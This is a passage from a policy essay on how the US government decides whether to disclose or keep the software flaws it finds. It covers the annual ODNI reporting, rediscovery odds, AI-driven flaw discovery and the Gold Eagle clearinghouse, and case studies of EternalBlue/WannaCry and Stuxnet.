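The 2017 charter called for an annual report but made sending it to Congress optional. A statute passed in December 2019, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, made reporting to Congress mandatory. Every year, the Director of National Intelligence must give the intelligence committees a classified count of the flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws the agencies disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. Since March 2022, the director has also had to publish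 the appendix. An intelligence agency that significantly changes how it decides what to submit must tell the committees within 30 days. An administration can therefore loosen the rules, but it would have trouble hiding the change from Congress.

### Thirty-nine flaws

ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* contains the first specific figures the government released about the process. It is a single page. In fiscal year 2023 the agencies disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number since patched is "unknown", because the intelligence community does not collect that information. (The page also cites its legal basis as section 6270 of Public Law 116-92. The correct section is 6720, so someone seems to have swapped two digits.)

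The missing patch figure is odd, since Congress specifically asked for it. Vendors usually announce their fixes, so an analyst could look up 39 of them fairly quickly. The omission also suggests that the agencies consider their job done once they have told the manufacturer, although a disclosed flaw remains just as dangerous until somebody fixes it.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published the page in January 2025. In Zetter's reading of the law, ODNI should have released appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 it had released only this one. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public still could not see how many decisions were unanimous, or how often agencies that wanted to use a flaw outvoted those that wanted to fix it. Researchers have suggested improvements, such as the seven steps that Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* proposed to the Biden administration to make the process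 more accountable while leaving the government some flexibility.

Officials have said for years that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws that go through the review. This can't be checked against the appendix, which omits the number the board kept. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new flaws the board reviewed that year, it kept about three, and if they were half, it kept 29. The ten reconsidered flaws make the 90% figure slightly harder to believe. Zetter takes them to be flaws the board had voted to keep in previous years, and at three a year the board would have needed more than three years to accumulate ten. It may have been clearing a backlog, or it may keep more flaws than officials have implied.

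Even an accurate disclosure rate would be a poor measure of risk. An agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep secret one that gave access to half the world's office computers, and its disclosure rate would be 90%.

### The officials' defense

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, defended the process in a statement reprinted in *Document* (Sauter, 2017). He argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile governments would keep looking for flaws and using them. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, had made much the same case a few months earlier. Joyce added that exploits help the government identify attackers and gather evidence of crimes, and that he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found. He also rejected the opposite policy of keeping every flaw secret, which he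 said many nations had chosen.

This is a persuasive argument against disclosing every flaw. Hardly any intelligence service could work under that rule, and some of the people it spies on are planning attacks. The argument helps less in deciding which flaws to keep secret, or how many. Joyce dismissed talk of "massive stockpiles" and promised that annual reports with figures would prove him right. The first figures came out more than seven years later and didn't include the size of the stockpile.

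Joyce's other main argument was that American disclosures are unlikely to fix the flaws that adversaries are using. The more often the NSA and its Chinese counterpart find the same flaws, the more the NSA exposes Americans to attack by keeping those flaws secret.

### The chance that someone else finds it

Researchers call this rediscovery, and a formula shows why the rate matters. If the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw is *r* every year, the chance that nobody else finds it is 1 − *r* in one year and (1 − *r*)^*t* over *t* years. The chance that somebody does find it within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

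Two 2017 studies estimated *r*. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put it at 5.7% a year in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put it at 15% to 20% in *Taking Stock*.

| Years kept | At 5.7% a year | At 15% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 56% | 67% |
| 10 | 44% | 80% | 89% |

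At the lower rate, a flaw kept for five years will probably stay secret. At 15%, someone else has more likely than not found it. The bottom row also applies to an agency that keeps ten unrelated flaws for one year. The chance that someone else finds at least one of them is 44% to 89%.

The studies' results differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. The RAND researchers studied about 200 exploits from a private group whose skilled developers had taken time to find and build them, so the flaws were presumably hard for others to find too. The researchers could also recognize a rediscovery only if it became public. They would have missed any flaw that a foreign intelligence service had also found and kept secret, so their 5.7% rediscovery rate is probably too low for judging the danger from other spies.

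Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports among more than 4,000 flaws in popular software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. Many researchers search this code, often with similar tools and in the hope of a reward, so they often find the same flaws. The 15% to 20% figure is therefore a better guide to flaws in popular products and may be too high for the obscure flaws that agencies like to keep. The VEP's records could resolve some of this uncertainty. ODNI could publish how many of the ten reconsidered flaws, if any, the board disclosed because others had started using them, without describing the flaws.

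The formula doesn't account for differences in *r* between flaws. In the RAND data, about a quarter became useless within a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. As Zetter notes, the typical lifetime was about seven years, so agencies may be using some of their flaws for a long time. The formula also leaves out who rediscovers a flaw, which matters because a friendly researcher will report it and get it fixed.

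The biggest omission is theft. A thief doesn't need to rediscover anything and can take a whole collection of exploits at once, exposing every flaw in it on the same day. The NSA lost an exploit called EternalBlue this way. Nobody outside knows the yearly chance of such a theft, but if it were 2%, the five-year risk at RAND's rate would rise from 25% to 33%. Joyce said that the government had to guard its flaws as carefully as the military guards its weapons. Annex B has a question about how likely attackers are to discover a flaw or otherwise learn of it, which could include stealing it, but no separate question about how well the agency that wants to keep the flaw protects its secrets.

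### Britain and China

Britain's electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of its own equities process in 2018. It resembles the American one. Disclosure is the default, officials review the flaws they keep secret, and the hardest cases go to a committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive branch. The main difference is that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge from outside the agency, oversees the process. The closest American equivalent is the congressional committees that read the board's reports.

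China, by contrast, has since September 2021 required companies that make or supply software and network equipment there to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Except in special cases, researchers may not publish details of a flaw before a fix is available. They also may not give those details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A 2023 Atlantic Council study found that the ministry's system passes reports on to China's main civilian intelligence service.

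This gives some support to Joyce's point about disarmament, since China's spies can learn of new flaws without having to find them. But it also makes it riskier for the NSA to keep a flaw secret in any product sold in China. If the manufacturer's engineers there find the same flaw, they must tell the Chinese government within two days.

### AI and the flood of flaws

Both rediscovery studies came out years before AI models could search software for flaws at scale. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 13, more than twice the total for 2025. AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The hurry to install patches may also be causing failures, including the NSA outage in November.

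In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States has to change how it decides which flaws to keep secret for offensive operations. Daniel's opinion carries some weight because he spent years trying to make the existing process work. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues more broadly that governments, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure should coordinate disclosure, and notes that both the United States and China are developing AI that finds flaws.

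AI most directly affects rediscovery, because many people pointing similar models at the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Nobody has measured the new rediscovery rate for the kind of flaws that agencies keep. If it were 50% a year, the chance that someone else had found a given flaw would be 75% after two years, and a yearly review would be far too slow. The board would need to review each flaw again every few weeks, or whenever a stronger model came out.

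The number of flaws is also a problem. The charter's deadlines suit a process that discloses 39 flaws a year, with senior officials discussing the difficult cases. If the NSA used AI to find several thousand, the board could not debate each one. It would have to sort most of them by rule, and whoever wrote the rule would in effect decide which of those flaws to keep secret.

AI can also weaken the case for disclosure. If a program contains hundreds of flaws that AI can find, fixing the one the NSA knows about may not protect anyone much. Manufacturers and their customers are already struggling to keep up with existing patches. On the other hand, an agency that can quickly find a replacement has less reason to keep any particular flaw secret. Which effect is larger probably varies by program and depends on whether AI eventually exhausts a program's flaws or keeps finding more.

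### Gold Eagle and its critics

The Trump administration has responded mainly by building a new system for handling flaws that AI finds. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The clearinghouse works with companies that volunteer. It is supposed to prevent duplicate searches, confirm that reported flaws are real and help distribute patches.

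The White House (2026) announced a clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it was already receiving reports of flaws. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Others expected less. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect the data. The omission is serious because a list of unpatched flaws in critical software would be very valuable to a thief. In *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap*, Hsiao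 (2026) considered it an open question whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed as well as found. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, but that the program might help organizations decide what to patch first.

The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to manufacturers through CISA's existing disclosure platform and does not replace the ordinary channels for reporting flaws or attacks. The 2015 law that protects participating companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Wiley Rein advised them to look at contracts and other protections in case it did.

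Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions the VEP. The omission may be harmless, because the charter excludes flaws that researchers report for prompt disclosure, and most reports to Gold Eagle are presumably of that kind. But the clearinghouse brings unpatched flaws to agencies including the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of. The announcement contains no promise that the NSA won't use a flaw before the patch comes out, and a company deciding whether to report its flaws might reasonably ask for that promise.

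The order also gives the NSA early access to the models themselves. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, objected that this makes it normal for AI labs to notify the government first rather than network defenders. If the NSA used those 30 days to look for flaws in other companies' software, the charter would presumably require it to submit what it found, but the order doesn't address this.

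### The NSA's request to the AI labs

In 2026 the NSA faced a similar decision about information it didn't control. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing models they had not yet released when their researchers discovered weaknesses in part of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The two companies reported them to the government and worked closely with officials on "what to disclose and when". They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

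*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks between the administration and the labs that began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Google also told the government about faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It's unclear whether all the labs paused. The joint statement did not announce a pause, but the labs are restricting access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*) and will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

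Slow repair is a good reason to withhold the details, as it is with a weakness in a trained model. No manufacturer can patch a mathematical weakness, so everyone who relies on the affected encryption has to replace it. The two labs expect their own replacement to take until the first half of 2027. The public did get a warning and a remedy on December 2, when the NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum encryption.

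A pause is harder to justify because it protects people only if nobody else is close to the same discovery, and here two companies had separately found weaknesses within months. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the labs quoted in their statement, argued that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research.

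The request also shows how much influence the NSA has gained outside any published process. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. Officially, the June order created a voluntary arrangement and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

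It is unclear whether the encryption findings ever went through the VEP. Under the 2010 policy, a flaw in NSA-approved encryption went to the NSA, which was responsible for submitting it to the board. The agency has reasons to want the public's encryption repaired and also to want to read other countries' messages, and the board gives other departments a say when those interests conflict. If the NSA and the labs settled the matter privately, the Department of Commerce may never have had its five days to object.

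## Warning the public about a stolen secret: EternalBlue

EternalBlue was a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows. According to former officials, the NSA used it in secret for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it online on April 14, 2017. Two major attacks soon used it. WannaCry locked hospitals out of their computers in May, NotPetya struck companies around the world in June, and both caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

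The NSA and Microsoft gave some of the warning that should come before an attack like WannaCry. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix two months before the attack. But no official told the public that thieves had a working government tool for exploiting the flaw. The NSA seems never to have publicly confirmed that EternalBlue was its tool, so outsiders know the agency's side mostly from former officials and employees who spoke anonymously.

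### From secret use to publication

At first the tool crashed so many of its targets that NSA staff called it "EternalBlueScreen", after Windows' blue error screen, and needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Dan Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* summarizes the Washington Post report in which former employees described this. One former employee said that if a target had discovered the tool and turned it on the United States, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

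Accounts differ on whether the NSA considered telling Microsoft about the flaw. According to Goodin's summary, some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should. Former employees quoted by Pulse Uganda said the agency never seriously considered it because the tool was so valuable. Both may be true if worried staff raised the question and their superiors never pursued it. The VEP barely operated in the early years of the tool's use, so other departments may have had no chance to argue for disclosure.

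The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016. They released a sample of tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder, according to *Buckeye*, a later study by the security company Symantec. The group said the tools came from the "Equation Group", the security industry's name for hackers widely believed to work for the NSA. A former senior official said the release set off a long discussion in the Obama administration. The tools had by then lost much of their intelligence value, so the administration decided that the NSA should alert the companies whose products were at risk.

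It isn't clear when the NSA told Microsoft. The agency may not have known in August 2016 exactly what the thieves had, but it had little reason for doubt by January 2017, when they published screenshots of a toolkit. Gianpaolo Russo, a fellow at Indiana University, notes that the toolkit included EternalBlue and interprets the screenshots as a warning that the thieves could release any of the tools at any time.

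The first public advice came on January 16, when US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security team that then issued federal cybersecurity alerts, recommended turning off an old version of the Windows file-sharing system and blocking file-sharing traffic at the edge of the network. CISA's *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017), the archived copy of the alert, cites only "public reporting" of a potential flaw as the reason. SecurityWeek's *US-CERT Issues Warning After Hackers Offer SMB Zero-Day* linked the alert to the Shadow Brokers' offer to sell a tool that exploits such a flaw.

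The advice was good, but US-CERT cautioned that following it might cut people off from shared files, and asked them to weigh that disruption against the benefits. A hospital's IT manager could hardly make that judgment without knowing whether the threat was real.

In February, Microsoft canceled its monthly security updates for the first time, citing an undisclosed last-minute problem. On March 14 it released the fix without naming who had reported the flaw. Two days later, US-CERT urged everyone to install it, in an alert archived as CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017). The alert warned that an attacker could take control of an affected computer, but did not mention that anyone had a tool to do so.

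Officials were more direct in private. Homeland Security ran an "aggressive awareness campaign" among its industry partners soon after the fix came out, according to a Reuters story that Fortune published as *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017). "This one, we knew it could be a problem," an official told Reuters.

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, a month after Microsoft released the fix. Microsoft replied in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already fixed most of the flaws involved, and that the remaining tools didn't work on versions of Windows it still supported. Satter (2017) reported in *Microsoft says users are protected from alleged NSA malware* that the statement had calmed fears of havoc across the internet. Hackett (2017) compared the release in *Data Sheet* to a bomb that had turned out to be a dud.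 Microsoft's statement was true but perhaps too reassuring, because a great many computers were not up to date and so were still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

US-CERT took the release more seriously. Its April 15 alert, archived as CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), warned that the tools "may pose a critical threat" and advised people to retire software that Microsoft no longer supported. The alert named the Shadow Brokers but didn't say whose tools they had released. The first global attack using EternalBlue came four weeks later.

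### The damage

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread between computers by itself. It began on Friday, May 12. By Monday it had reached more than 300,000 machines in about 150 countries, according to Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser. On Friday evening, a security researcher named Marcus Hutchins had found and triggered a "kill switch" in the software, which stopped it from locking more computers.

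The best account of the harm comes from England, where the attack hit the National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, published a report in October 2017 and corrected some of its figures the following April. The corrected version, *Investigation* (2018), reports that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 (originally 81) of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 mostly shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organizations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices.

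NHS England counted 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer lost their appointments, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organizations reported no harm to patients, although this depended on trusts reporting it themselves. Nobody had worked out what the disruption cost the NHS, and NHS England said it had no plans to count the canceled appointments exactly.

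On May 15 Bossert said, based on a conversation with his British counterpart, that the attack had caused "extremely minimal" disruption to patient care in Britain. In December, at a White House briefing where he blamed North Korea for the attack, he said it had put lives at risk. More information had come in by then, but the subject had also changed from whether the NSA was to blame to his accusation against North Korea.

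NotPetya followed on June 27. It mainly destroyed data, though it looked like ransomware. It spread from Ukraine to companies in many other countries. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. The estimate of billions of dollars covers the whole attack, and EternalBlue's share is unknown because NotPetya also spread in other ways. Companies and their insurers later went to court over who should pay.

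### What officials could have said

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, gave the NSA credit for telling Microsoft. He complained that no senior official had then told the world, "This one is very serious, and we need to protect ourselves." An official would have found it hard to say this without admitting that the NSA had made the tool.

A vague warning was defensible in January because Microsoft hadn't released a fix, and details would have shown other attackers where to look. That argument mostly stopped applying when Microsoft released the fix on March 14, because the fix itself showed where the flaw was. The remaining secrets were that a working tool existed, who had made it and who had stolen it. Defenders needed to know only that the tool existed and roughly how much time they had.

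A three-sentence notice in March might have been adequate: "A criminal group has threatened to release tools that attack Windows. We believe this update blocks at least one of them. Install it this week, and disconnect any computer that can't install it." This would not have described the tool or named its maker. Microsoft could have issued the notice instead of the government, which would have made the source less obvious.

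The NSA would still have had reasons to object to a fuller warning. An official who said the threat was real would have been saying that the stolen tools were genuine, and foreign governments could have taken this as confirmation of what they already suspected. It might also have shown the thieves how much the NSA knew about what they had taken, or provoked them into publishing sooner. The last worry is reasonable, because an earlier release would have left even less time to install the fix. But the Shadow Brokers could already see the fix, and they had been advertising the tools as the Equation Group's since August. By March a fuller warning would have harmed the NSA much less than it would have a year earlier.

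After April 14 even the tool was public, and US-CERT did use the words "critical threat". The only important fact it still withheld was the tool's origin. Disclosing it might have made some people take the alert more seriously, since a tool that a leading intelligence agency had refined for years was more dangerous than most. But reporters were already calling the tools the NSA's, so official confirmation would probably have added little.

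### Whether a fuller warning would have helped

The NHS's experience gives some reason to doubt that a more alarming warning would have helped. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent trusts critical alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking them to install Microsoft's fix. Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected were running Windows 7, for which the fix was free, but their owners hadn't installed it. NHS Digital had also inspected the cybersecurity of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The organizations that followed its advice were mostly those that already had fairly good security, while the vulnerable ones tended to overestimate how ready they were.

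One change in May was that people with authority got involved. Before the attack, nobody at national level checked whether trusts had acted on the alerts, and NHS Digital couldn't order them to. On Friday, the day of the attack, NHS England told health care providers to confirm by midnight that they had installed the fix or taken other protective steps. Its staff also worked with the companies that run doctors' computers. By Sunday evening, 3,486 practices (44%) had the necessary updates. The auditors don't say how many had them on Friday morning, so the figure doesn't show how much improved over the weekend, but it does suggest that much of the earlier delay wasn't technical.

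A fuller warning in March could have given NHS England a reason to make the same demand two months earlier. This seems a better argument for such a warning than the hope that thousands of IT managers would have read another alert more carefully.

The American experience with WannaCry is weak evidence that a frank warning helps. Bossert and his colleagues said it showed that preparation works, because Homeland Security had warned its industry partners and American organizations suffered less than those in many other countries. But the attack reached Asia and Europe first, and Hutchins triggered the kill switch on Friday evening in Britain, when it was still afternoon in America. The regions of England that WannaCry hit early in the day also fared worse than the rest, and NHS England thought timing was the likely reason. Bossert admitted that "to some degree, we got lucky".

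NotPetya is harder to reconcile with the view that warnings work. It came six weeks after WannaCry, which had publicized the danger more than any official warning could have, and it still did enormous damage. This was partly because, once inside a company's network, it could reach fully updated computers by other routes. But EternalBlue was still useful to the attackers, so many organizations evidently hadn't installed the fix even then. A fuller warning in March would probably have reduced the harm from WannaCry, perhaps substantially in places like the NHS, but done less to reduce the harm from NotPetya.

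### Three accounts of who was to blame

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft published *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, in which its president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile software flaws. He compared the theft of EternalBlue to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to software makers instead of keeping, selling or using them. Smith also accepted that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" for dealing with such attacks, and said its customers had to keep their computers up to date.

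The next day a reporter asked Bossert whether more of the tools stolen from the NSA were in circulation. He said he couldn't discuss how the government did its business. WannaCry, he said, was "not a tool developed by the NSA to hold ransom data". Other people had indeed built the ransomware, but he didn't say who had developed the part that let it spread. In December another reporter asked how much the NSA was to blame, and he answered "not at all", although he added that the government needed to protect its tools better. When asked whether the government had kept this flaw secret, he said only that he believed it predated the Trump administration.

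Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, said the NHS could have prevented the "relatively unsophisticated attack" by following basic good practice. The auditors found that every infected NHS organization either hadn't installed the Windows fix or was running a version Microsoft no longer supported. Even these organizations could have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly. The health department had received warnings about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but didn't publish its formal response until two months after it.

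These accounts are compatible, because each describes a different point at which someone could have prevented the damage. North Korea's hackers and the Shadow Brokers are in a different class from the people who failed to stop them, because they chose to do harm. Security experts told Reuters that the Shadow Brokers and the users who hadn't updated were more directly responsible than the NSA. But those closest to the damage didn't necessarily have the best chance to prevent it. When WannaCry struck, the fix had been available to the hospitals for 59 days, while the NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years.

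If the NSA had told Microsoft around 2012, the fix would have had years to reach hospitals through routine updates and the replacement of old computers. EternalBlue would then have been of little use to anyone who stole it in 2016. But the NSA would have lost the intelligence that the tool produced in the meantime, which former employees considered very valuable and nobody outside the agency can assess. Keeping the flaw secret may therefore have been reasonable, at least for the first year or two. Keeping it secret for five years is harder to defend, given how widely people used Windows and how clearly some of the NSA's own staff saw the danger.

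Losing the tool is even harder to excuse, because guarding it well would not have meant giving up any intelligence. The NSA does deserve some credit for what it did after the theft. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Bruce Schneier argued that the agency's private warning prevented a true disaster, since without it the Shadow Brokers would have published a tool that worked on nearly every Windows computer. This is a fair point, but it would be stronger if the agency gave the warning promptly, and the public does not know when it did.

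Microsoft's share of the blame is smaller than its critics suggested, at least in England. By February 2017 the company had built a fix for Windows XP, a version from 2001, according to The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017). It gave that fix away only after WannaCry. Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017), relaying a Financial Times report, reports that until then only users of newer versions had been sent the free update. This looks bad beside Smith's complaint about stockpiling, but only about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran XP, and they made up a minority of the devices with problems. Some were built into scanners that hospitals couldn't update themselves, so a free fix might not have reached them.

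### Another group already had related tools

In May 2019 Symantec reported that the NSA had probably lost control of some of its methods before the Shadow Brokers appeared. An espionage group that Symantec calls Buckeye had used a version of DoublePulsar, one of the tools the Shadow Brokers later leaked, against a target in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. Symantec doesn't name countries in its reports, as CBS News noted, but others link the group to China. US prosecutors charged three of its alleged members in 2017.

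As far as Symantec could tell, Buckeye didn't have EternalBlue itself. It installed DoublePulsar with a tool it had built, which used two Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed one in the same March 2017 update that blocked EternalBlue, but didn't learn of the other until Symantec reported it in September 2018. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also differed from the leaked one and seemed newer, which suggests that it came from somewhere other than the leak.

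Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye got the tool. The group may have watched an NSA attack on a computer network and reconstructed the tool from the traffic it captured. Symantec thought this explanation fitted the evidence better than a theft or a rogue insider.

If that is right, tighter security would not have been enough to keep the tool secret. An agency that uses a tool against a capable opponent may be giving that opponent a copy, and the risk grows with every use. This risk is separate from theft and from someone else finding the same flaw. It also weakens the argument that the NSA can safely keep a flaw secret as long as nobody else seems to be using it. Buckeye's attacks went publicly unnoticed for about three years. The NSA may have known about them, and if so, it had a reason to warn Microsoft months before August 2016.

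### The accountability that followed

Official efforts to assign responsibility focused mostly on the attackers. In December 2017 the United States attributed WannaCry to North Korea, with the support of Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Bossert said the attribution was meant partly to shame the North Koreans, and conceded that the government could do little more to pressure them. In September 2018 the Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, whom it had little prospect of arresting.

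Two Americans went to prison for taking classified material home from the NSA. Nghia Pho, who developed hacking tools for the agency, was sentenced to five and a half years in 2018. Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded a huge quantity of documents and files over about two decades, was sentenced to nine years in 2019. Both men pleaded guilty to keeping national defense information without authorization. Prosecutors never publicly showed that either man was the Shadow Brokers' source, and nobody has publicly identified the group's members, so the two cases don't explain how EternalBlue leaked.

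The government has also published no inquiry into the agency that reportedly made and lost the tool, although the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* ranked the loss among the worst security debacles in the history of US intelligence. In England, by contrast, Parliament's auditors investigated the organizations that the tool had harmed. Within six months of WannaCry, they had told the public which hospitals turned patients away, how many trusts had failed their inspections and which official warnings had gone unheeded.

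The NSA presumably investigated the theft, and the congressional intelligence committees may have seen the results. At first the agency had good reason to say nothing, because investigators hunting a thief don't want to reveal what they know. That reason has weakened in the decade since the Shadow Brokers first appeared, and the tools they leaked have long been public. Without exposing anything still in use, the government could probably now say whether an insider or an outside hacker took the tools, when the NSA found out, and when it told Microsoft.

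## Responding to a worm the government would not acknowledge: Stuxnet

When EternalBlue leaked, the NSA knew the tool was its own and could tell Microsoft what to fix. But in 2010, after a program called Stuxnet had spread to American computers, officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to work out what it did and whom to warn. News reports later attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. If those reports are right, DHS spent months defending the country against its own government's weapon, possibly without knowing it.

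### What Stuxnet was for and how far it spread

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It was apparently designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It made these fast-spinning machines run at the wrong speeds until they broke, while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. CBS News reported in 2012 that Stuxnet had destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges. Iran admitted that computer code had caused problems but played down any lasting damage.

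The best figures on Stuxnet's spread come from Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011. Symantec began monitoring the worm's traffic on July 20, 2010. By September 29 it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had found infections in more than 155 countries. The count left out computers that couldn't reach the attackers' servers. It also became less reliable in late August, when Iran apparently started blocking the traffic.

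Every copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace it backward. Using 3,280 copies, its researchers traced about 12,000 infections across 1,800 computer domains to ten original infections at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. Symantec concluded that the worm had spread beyond those organizations through their work with partners. Most of the traced infections came from a version built in March 2010, about three months before a Belarusian security company reported the worm.

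Only a small share of the infected computers were in the United States. Symantec's September figures implied about 900. In November its director of threat intelligence, Dean Turner, told senators the number was a little over 1,600, of which 50 had the Siemens industrial software the worm targeted. Turner's worldwide total was only about 44,000, so Symantec was evidently counting in more than one way. Siemens knew of 15 infected industrial customers worldwide, but acknowledged that others might not have told it.

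### Who made it

No government has admitted making Stuxnet. The main account of its origin comes from the New York Times reporter David Sanger, who wrote in June 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it in an operation called Olympic Games. In *Sanger Attributes Stuxnet to United States and Israel* (2012), the law professor Jack Goldsmith found the attribution credible but noted that it rested on interviews with unnamed officials.

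According to ProPublica's summary of Sanger's story, a programming error exposed the worm in 2010. President Obama considered halting the operation, but the administration decided to speed it up. Some officials, including Vice President Joe Biden, blamed the Israelis for the error. Biden reportedly said, "They went too far." It remains unclear who was responsible. In an interview with Michigan Public (2012), Sanger said the mistake let the worm spread to an Iranian engineer's computer. He dated the spread to the end of 2010, which must be a slip, since the Belarusian company had reported the worm that June.

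The journalist Kim Zetter reached the same conclusion in her book *Countdown to Zero Day*. "Oh, we know," she told the podcast Darknet Diaries. "It was the US and Israel." Her account isn't fully independent of Sanger's. In a review on a security mailing list, Aitel (2014) complained that Zetter had reworked some of Sanger's material, though he praised her for matching the dates of the worm's versions to inspectors' records of replaced centrifuges. Those records help show what Stuxnet did at Natanz, but not who sent it.

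Richard Clarke, a former White House official, told Smithsonian Magazine that it was "pretty clear" the United States was responsible for Stuxnet, but this was his opinion, not an official admission. As of July 2016, according to R&D World, neither the American nor the Israeli government had acknowledged any involvement, and neither appears to have done so since. Most experts accept Sanger's attribution, but it is still based on reporting rather than official confirmation, and any criticism of the US government for hiding its role depends on that attribution.

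### The official response

In the United States, ICS-CERT handled the response to Stuxnet. This DHS team deals with attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places like factories and power plants. Sean McGurk, who oversaw the team, described the first week of the response to Pradhan (2018) in *Cybersecurity can't be seen in isolation*. A partner agency in Germany called on July 10, 2010, about an unusual piece of malware. By that afternoon, the analysts could tell that it was very sophisticated and aimed at one manufacturer's equipment. Encryption slowed their work, but by midday on July 12 they had begun to understand how serious the malware might be. They issued their first public notice five days later.

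The team also tested the worm at the Idaho National Laboratory. McGurk described the work at a November 2010 hearing, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Security--2010* (2011). The manufacturer's staff helped set up real control equipment, and the analysts then released Stuxnet on it to see what it would do.

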